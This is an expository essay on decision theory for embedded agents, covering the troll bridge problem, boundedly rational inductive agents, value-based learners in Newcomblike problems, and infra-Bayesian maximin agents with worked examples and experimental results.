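The troll bridge problem, which Demski wrote up from results by Sam Eisenstat, suggests that an agent that combines learning with logic can reason its way out of a good action. The agent can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or stay where it is for 0. If it crosses for a bad reason, such as a fault in its logic, a troll destroys the bridge and the payoff is −10. The problem grew out of the earlier example in which an action has a high payoff only if Peano arithmetic is consistent. An agent that acts only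 on proofs can't prove that such a bridge is safe, so it is reasonable for it to stay, but an agent that uses probabilities should be able to weigh the risk.

Suppose the agent assigns probability 1 to whatever its logic proves and 0 to whatever its logic refutes. It follows three rules in order:

- If it gives crossing a probability of 0, it crosses.
- If it gives staying a probability of 0, it stays.
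- Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and stays if they are equal.

The first two rules are a form of the chicken rule and ensure that the expected utilities in the third are defined. If the agent crosses because of the first rule, the troll destroys the bridge. Let X be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose X is provable and the agent crosses.
2. Since X is provable, the agent is certain of it. Under the third rule, crossing would then be worth −10 and staying 0, so the agent would have stayed.
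3. The agent must therefore have crossed because of the first rule. The troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets −10.
4. So if X is provable, X is true. The agent's own logic can carry out steps 1 to 3, so by Löb's theorem it proves X.
5. The agent is now certain that crossing would give it −10, and it stays.

If the agent had given its logic a 1% chance of being inconsistent and weighed the risk, crossing would have been worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. But the derivation doesn't use the agent's estimate of that risk. The agent would still stay if the troll only charged it a cent.

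Sauer, a commenter, objected that step 2 assumes the agent knows everything its logic can prove. A more limited agent might not have found the proof of X, and might cross because crossing looked better. The reply is that the agent only has to respect the proofs it has found, and that an agent that searches long enough will eventually find this one.

Exploration does not help, because the troll also punishes crossing at random, which is not a good reason to cross. A simple learner that does no logic can still cross on ordinary days and collect 10 each time, provided its initial estimate for crossing is high enough. Demski argues that an exploring agent based on logical induction could also cross safely for a long time, until one day it finds the proof and stops. According to *Passing Troll Bridge*, if the agent's market raises a sentence's price to $1 as soon as someone proves it, the agent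 probably ends up refusing to cross. The original market has a loophole that seems to allow the same failure.

People disagree about whether the agent has made a mistake. X is true, if only because the agent doesn't cross. Anyone who knew the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge would be right to expect an explosion. Critics object that the agent shouldn't use this inference while it is still deciding. In a similar case, a chess player sees that moving her queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves. But she reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the next three moves, so she plays something else. She has treated the move as evidence about herself before working out what it leads to.

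A causal theorist would make the same complaint about an evidential agent that gives up smoking because of the lesion. Demski has defended evidential decision theory against such complaints, but he concedes that his defences don't work for the troll bridge. His later post *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* considers treating beliefs about untaken actions as subjective, constrained only by a few coherence conditions. The agent could then prove X and still expect 10 from crossing, which blocks the derivation at step 2. But weak conditions may also let an agent keep believing that the ten-dollar bill is worthless.

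Dropping the chicken rule would also block this derivation, but it would bring back the spurious proofs the rule was meant to prevent.

### Hypotheses that promise rewards

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids the problem by assigning no value at all to the options an agent doesn't take. The agent faces an endless series of decision problems. In each round it chooses an option, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It has a list of hypotheses. A hypothesis only has to recommend an option in each round and promise a reward for taking it, and need not describe the world.

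A *boundedly rational inductive agent*, or BRIA, meets two criteria:

- **No overestimation.** The average of (estimate − reward) over the first T rounds must tend to zero or less as T grows.
- **Coverage.** A hypothesis may promise more than the agent's own estimate in only finitely many rounds, unless the agent has good grounds for rejecting it. To have such grounds, the agent must keep testing the hypothesis by taking the options it recommends. The hypothesis's record, which is the sum of (reward − promise) over the tests so far, must tend to minus infinity along the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

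In the five-and-ten problem with rewards of 0.5 and 1, one hypothesis recommends taking the ten and promises a reward of 1. Every test of it yields that reward, so its record stays at 0 and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate must therefore be 1. Since the agent may not overestimate its reward, it must also earn 1 on average, so it must almost always take the ten. The agent can't go on believing that the ten is worthless, because a hypothesis that promises more than the agent expects gets tested.

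The main theorem is that such agents can be computed. Suppose a program can list the hypotheses, and each runs in *O*(*g*(*t*)) time in round *t*. Then some algorithm is a BRIA for all of them and runs in *O*(*g*(*t*) × *q*(*t*)) time, where *q* can grow as slowly as one likes. Apart from trivial cases, no BRIA runs within the hypotheses' own time bound, so the agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it judges.

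The algorithm holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice and estimate, pays its bid and collects the reward. Suppose the hypothesis that favours the ten has a wealth of 0.6 and its rival bids 0.5 for taking the five. The first wins, pays 0.6, receives 1 and now has enough to bid its full promise. Hypotheses that promise too much lose their money. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, for example 1/(*n* × *i*²) in round *n* for the *i*th hypothesis on the list. A hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity, so even one with a very poor record can eventually afford another test. The total allowance per round shrinks to zero, so the agent's average overestimation does too.

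The theory also covers problems in which an option's payoff depends on the agent's own choice. Suppose option *a*₀ pays 0.5, and option *a*₁ pays 1 if the agent's program chooses *a*₀ on this problem and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that knew both payoffs would know its own choice and would then prefer the other option. A BRIA need not consider what *a*₁ would have paid. It gets 0 whenever it takes *a*₁, while *a*₀ always pays the expected 0.5, so it learns to take *a*₀ almost every time.

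More generally, if the agent can efficiently identify an option that guarantees some reward in each round, it will earn at least that much on average. It therefore learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and Oesterheld and colleagues say that BRIAs' choices generally agree with evidential decision theory. A similar result holds for rewards that are fixed but unpredictable. If one option pays a distant binary digit of π and another pays a known amount *x*, the agent learns to choose the digit when *x* is below 0.5 and *x* when it is above.

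### Two such agents in a game

When two BRIAs play the same game round after round, each earns in the long run at least what it could guarantee with a single fixed action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, always defecting guarantees 1. Dividing the payoffs by 5 fits them to the theory's scale. Conversely, for any mix of outcomes that gives both players more than this minimum, such as mutual cooperation, some BRIAs settle arbitrarily close to it.

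This resembles a well-known result about ordinary repeated games, but players in those games cooperate because they fear punishment later, whereas a BRIA tries to maximise only its reward in the current round. Standard learning methods that do the same, such as playing the best reply to the opponent's past behaviour, end in mutual defection.

Cooperation can last only if the hypothesis "defect, and expect 3.1" fails when tested. The agents average about 3, which is less than the hypothesis predicts, so each must keep testing it. For the tests to fail, the opponent must often defect in the same rounds. The theorem shows that this happens for some pairs of agents, but does not guarantee it for every pair. Like program equilibrium, it allows unequal outcomes, including the one in which Alice averages 1.5 and Bob 4, and it does not determine which outcome the players reach.

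These guarantees concern only the long run. A BRIA may do anything in its first million rounds, and the theory provides no method for making a single important decision well. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this limitation because they doubt that any theory could specify the best way for an agent with limited computing power to approach every problem.

### Reinforcement learners and predictors

Bell and colleagues study methods that engineers already use for reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and reward. A value-based learner estimates the reward for each action in each situation, called a Q-value, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The theory behind these methods assumes that rewards depend only on the situation and the action. In a *Newcomblike decision process*, rewards can also depend on the agent's policy, which here means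 the probabilities with which it chooses each action.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability *p* that the agent will take one box, and she fills the opaque box with that probability. A full opaque box is worth 10 and the transparent one 5. The expected rewards are

- one box: 10*p*
- two boxes: 10*p* + 5
- the policy as a whole: *p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*) × (10*p* + 5) = 5 + 5*p*

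The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. But suppose a learner takes one box 95% of the time and explores by taking two the other 5%. It averages 9.5 when it takes one box and 14.5 when it takes two, so it switches to mostly taking two. Once it takes two boxes 95% of the time, it averages 5.5 when it takes two and 0.5 when it takes one, so it keeps mostly taking two and averages 5.25 overall.

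A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. Bell and colleagues prove a general result: if a value-based learner's policy converges, it must converge to a ratifiable one, provided that the learner's Q-values become accurate and it takes the highest-valued action with a probability approaching 1. In their Newcomb problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable. A learner that stops exploring can get stuck on one-boxing, because it never finds out that two boxes would pay more. Exploration makes the agent worse off in this problem, even though what it learns is accurate.

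Some learners never settle on a policy. In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, the agent goes to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death chooses between the cities with the same probabilities as the agent. The agent gets 10 if it avoids Death and 0 if it doesn't. Choosing each city half the time is the best policy and the only ratifiable one. An ε-exploring learner can't follow it because it always favours one city. If it goes to Damascus 95% of the time, Damascus earns it 0.5 on average and Aleppo 9.5. Its estimates gradually shift until it favours Aleppo, and then they shift back.

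A *softmax* learner, which chooses actions with probabilities that rise smoothly with their Q-values, can do better. In simulations of a lopsided version of the problem, it reliably found the ratifiable policy if it reduced its randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action problem where such a learner almost surely never converges. The only ratifiable policy in that problem is to choose all three actions equally often, and whenever the learner gets close to this policy, what it learns moves it away again.

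These results depend on a predictor who knows the agent's probabilities but not the outcome of each random choice. If she predicted every actual choice, including exploratory ones, with 99% accuracy, the learner would find that taking one box earns far more, and would do so. BRIAs learn to take one box under the same assumption, since the box must be full whenever they take it alone. Bell and colleagues consider their version more realistic for AI systems, because people may read a program's probabilities from its code without foreseeing each random draw.

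They suggest that a learner could estimate the value of whole policies instead of single actions, though they don't know how practical this would be. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* cites their results as a reason to evaluate policies more directly, and its agent ranks policies by their worst-case performance.

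## Choosing against the worst case: infra-Bayesian agents

An agent that ranks policies by their worst-case performance needs to know which cases to consider. In infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, the agent's belief is a set B of environments. Each environment gives the probability of every observation, whatever the agent has done and seen so far. The agent has no probabilities for the environments themselves. It values a policy at the lowest expected utility the policy has in any environment in B, and picks the policy with the highest value:

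value(π) = min EU(π, e), over every environment e in B

best policy = arg max value(π)

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* applies the maximin rule, which picks the option with the best worst case, to a machine with two levers that each pay 1 or nothing. The first lever pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities may change unpredictably every round. In the worst environment they are 0.3 and 0.4, so the agent pulls the second lever, even if the first has paid more so far, and can count on an average of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent must first choose a prior within those ranges. Some priors favour the first lever, though a uniform one also favours the second.

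Kosoy and Appel (who writes as Diffractor) explain their motive in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. An agent that is smaller than its world cannot hold an exact description of it, so none of its hypotheses is exactly true. The agent may still know a property of the world, such as "every second bit is 0". It can represent this knowledge as the set of all environments with that property, which leaves the other bits open. Reflective oracles deal with the same problem by enlarging the agent's class of hypotheses until it includes the truth, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be true but incomplete.

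Models that use a set of probabilities instead of a single one have a long history, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*. In the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy says infra-Bayesianism adds some work on the update rule, a combination with reinforcement learning, and the application to problems like Newcomb's.

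### Updating without abandoning the plan

A maximin agent that updates in the obvious way can lose its reason to follow its own plan. Kosoy and Appel's example has a fair coin, which the agent sees before saying "heads" or "tails". In the first environment it earns 1 for naming the side that landed up and 0 otherwise. In the second it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Saying "tails" on tails helps in the first environment and costs nothing in the second, so only the answer on heads is in question:

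| Answer on heads | First environment | Second environment | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent plans to say "tails" if the coin lands heads. The coin then lands heads. If the agent forgets about the tails branch, each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the plan no longer looks better than the alternative.

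The remedy is to store with each environment the expected utility of the branches that did not happen, which here is 0.5 for the first environment and 0.25 for the second. Adding these numbers back reproduces the table, so the agent still says "tails". *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, a later post in the sequence, proves that an agent that updates this way always agrees with its earlier self about which policy is better. Dai's updateless agent gets the same agreement by never updating. To calculate the stored numbers, the agent must know what it would have done in every branch it did not reach. The post acknowledges that this is a theoretical ideal that real agents don't meet.

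### Unlimited reward for a false prediction

Newcomb's predictor responds to the agent's policy, but the environments in B respond to its actions. Kosoy and Appel represent the predictor by including in B one environment for each prediction. If the agent's action ever contradicts an environment's prediction, the agent receives an infinite reward, which they call Nirvana.

| | Prediction "one box", opaque box full | Prediction "two boxes", opaque box empty | Worst case |
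|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 1,000,000 | ∞ | 1,000,000 |
| Takes two boxes | ∞ | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The worst case is always the environment where the prediction is correct, because a false prediction would give the agent infinite utility. The agent therefore takes one box.

The cells for impossible worlds, which caused trouble in Cartesian frames, here hold a value that the minimum never selects, so the agent doesn't have to work out what it would get by taking both boxes after the predictor predicted it would take only one. The agent looks at how each environment responds to each action and compares the minimums. It doesn't condition on its own choice, so the 0/0 problem cannot arise, and it doesn't have to suppose that its code returns something it does not return.

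The modeller must still mark which combinations are contradictory. This requires knowing which parts of the world are predictions of the agent, the same knowledge needed to draw the arrows from the function node in functional decision theory.

The device also requires deterministic policies. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between one box and two would have a 50% chance of contradicting either prediction, so its value would be infinite in both environments. Kosoy and Appel therefore treat a random number generator as part of the environment, and the agent chooses whether to consult it.

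An infra-Bayesian agent makes the same choice as an evidential agent in Newcomb's problem but a different one in some other problems, although a reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* thought the procedure looked equivalent to evidential decision theory. The infra-Bayesian agent compares whole policies by their worst-case value before any observation, so in counterfactual mugging it pays on tails, whereas an evidential agent refuses. It also refuses the honest researcher's request for $100 million, which an evidential agent pays. Kosoy describes this behaviour as more or less equivalent to functional decision theory.

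### Predictions that nothing can expose

The infinite reward deters a false prediction only if the agent has some chance of contradicting it. Take Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes again, where the million depends on what the agent would do on seeing a full box, but make the predictor perfect. Suppose the agent will take both boxes if the million is missing. Its two policies for a full box then have these values:

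| If the box is full | Prediction "one box", box full | Prediction "two boxes", box empty | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Takes two boxes | ∞ | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The top right-hand prediction is false, but the agent cannot disprove it, because the prediction is about what the agent would do with a full box and the agent sees an empty one. Both policies therefore have a worst case of 1,000, and the agent is indifferent between them, although taking one box would earn it a million.

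A little noise repairs this. Suppose that when the predictor expects the agent to take two boxes, she nevertheless fills the box 1% of the time:

| If the box is full | Prediction "one box" | Prediction "two boxes" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 1,000,000 | ∞ | 1,000,000 |
| Takes two boxes | ∞ | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 | 11,000 |

A one-boxer now has a 1% chance of exposing the false prediction, and 1% of infinity is still infinite. The agent therefore takes one box, as it would with any amount of noise above zero.

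*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* gives a version without infinite rewards, which scores outcomes by a loss between 0 and 1. When an action contradicts the prediction, the run stops and its probability drops out of the sum, which has the same effect as a loss of 0. This incentive is weaker, and it favors taking one box only when the problem is repeated. In one round of the noisy problem, both policies have a worst-case loss of 0.999 × 0.99 = 0.989, because a two-boxer who finds a full box has a loss of 0. Over two rounds, a contradiction in either round cancels the losses from both. The worst-case average loss for taking one box falls to 0.999 × 0.99² = 0.979, while for taking two it stays at 0.989. As the number of rounds grows, the worst-case average for taking one box approaches 0.001, the loss for winning a million.

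The noiseless problem does not satisfy the *pseudocausality* condition. A problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π\* such that any other policy is also optimal whenever everything that can happen under it is consistent with π\*. In the transparent problem, an agent with the two-box policy always sees an empty box and takes both boxes. This is consistent with the optimal policy, which differs only in what it does with a full box. But the two-box policy is not optimal, so the problem is not pseudocausal.

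The method can still succeed against a perfect predictor. Suppose instead that the predictor leaves the box empty if and only if she expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing it empty. The best policy is to take one box if it is empty and both if it is full. If the predictor wrongly left the box empty, the agent would take only that box and get nothing, which would expose her mistake. The agent's worst case is therefore $1,001,000. According to *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, the method works when the agent must make a bad situation worse to prevent it, but fails when the agent must give something up in a good situation to make that situation possible. Parfit's hitchhiker is an example of the second case, because a driver who wrongly distrusts him never takes him to the city, so the mistake is never exposed.

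Kosoy told the podcast AXRP (2021) that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes" of this kind. This is true of the version with infinite rewards if events can also have infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number. The infinite reward then counts even in situations the agent can't reach. An agent using this version chooses the same policy as one using updateless decision theory on any single problem that depends continuously on the policy. But infinitesimal probabilities are mathematically awkward, and they give the agent no way to learn about situations it never enters.

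### What the agent can learn

So far the agent has had the right set of environments from the start. A learning agent has several hypotheses, each a set of environments, and a prior probability for each. It values a policy by taking the worst case within each hypothesis and then averaging the results, weighted by the prior.

The agent's regret on a hypothesis is the best worst-case value that any policy has there, minus the worst-case value of the agent's own policy. A collection of hypotheses is learnable if some way of choosing policies brings the regret on each of them to zero as the agent gives more weight to the distant future. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* proves that if a collection is learnable, an agent that maximises the prior-weighted average learns it. So if the real world has one of the properties on the agent's list, a sufficiently patient agent earns about as much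 as it could have guaranteed by knowing that property from the beginning, even if it never finds the true environment.

The same holds for problems with predictors, provided they are pseudocausal. If the agent faces the same problem repeatedly and has the matching hypothesis, low regret requires it to take one box in Newcomb's problem and to pay in counterfactual mugging. But some collections are not learnable. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) gives the example of two environments in which the first action leads irreversibly to a good state or a bad one, and the action that leads to the good state in one environment leads to the bad state in the other. No agent can have low regret in both.

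These results do not determine how fast the agent learns. Appel and Kosoy took up that question in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), where a model assigns each action a set of probability distributions over outcomes. Their bounds use a quantity called the decision-estimation coefficient, which one can picture as a game:

1. The learner has an estimate of how the world responds to its actions, and chooses a probability for each action.
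2. An opponent chooses a mixture of models that the learner could hardly tell apart from its estimate by taking those actions. The average squared distance between the models' outcomes and the estimate's must be at most ε².
3. The coefficient is the regret that the opponent can force when the learner chooses as well as possible.

If the coefficient is small, a model on which the learner does badly must also produce data that would correct the learner's estimate. The 2025 version relaxes the limit on the opponent. A model at twice the permitted squared distance can still make up half of the mixture, so half of the learner's regret on that model counts instead of none.

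The lever experiment comes from the first working implementation, which followed in 2026. The agent also faced Newcomb's problem, with $10 in the opaque box and $1 in the transparent one. It took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55% and two boxes when it was below, which is the best policy in each case. But the program already contained the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and it calculated the prediction from each candidate policy. The test therefore shows that the agent picks the best policy when given a correct description of the problem, but doesn't show that it can learn to do so. The regret bounds for this agent also remain linear, so they don't guarantee that its average loss per round will shrink.

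### Whether the agent is too pessimistic

A maximin agent seems bound to choose a plan by how it would turn out in the worst case, however unlikely. Sensible people don't choose plans by what would happen if they had a stroke in the next few seconds, even though they might have one. The agent might also treat anything it doesn't understand, such as the output of a puzzling physics experiment, as the work of an enemy.

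Defenders reply that the agent is only as pessimistic as its sets of environments are wide. Suppose one action earns 8 and another earns 5, but both earn 0 if a meteor strikes. If the agent puts the ordinary world and the meteor in one set, both actions have a worst case of 0 and it has no reason to prefer either. If it treats them as separate hypotheses with probabilities of 95% and 5%, the actions are worth 7.6 and 4.75, so it still prefers the first. If every set contains a single environment, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian agent. In the 2026 experiments, an infra-Bayesian agent set up this way made the same choices as a Bayesian one.

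The same experiments measured what a wide set costs. One of two levers paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better lever could also cost the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent kept the safe and risky worlds in a single set, without probabilities. Each Bayesian agent in the table had a prior probability that its world was risky and took the action with the highest expected reward:

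| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent matched a Bayesian with an accurate prior when danger was common, and did far better than one with a badly wrong prior. When danger was rare, its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian's. An agent that pulls the worse lever 99 times has a regret of 39.6.

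The designer could have avoided this loss by giving the risky worlds a probability of 1%, but the designer would have had to know that they were rare, and an agent with that prior did badly when they were not. The reply is correct that pessimism is adjustable, but adjusting it well takes the kind of knowledge that a Bayesian needs to choose a good prior. Wide sets make most sense where that knowledge is missing and mistakes cause large losses.

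The designer has less freedom with predictors. If the agent assigned a 50% probability to each of Newcomb's two predictions instead of keeping them in one set, both options would have a 50% chance of an infinite reward, and the agent could no longer rank them.
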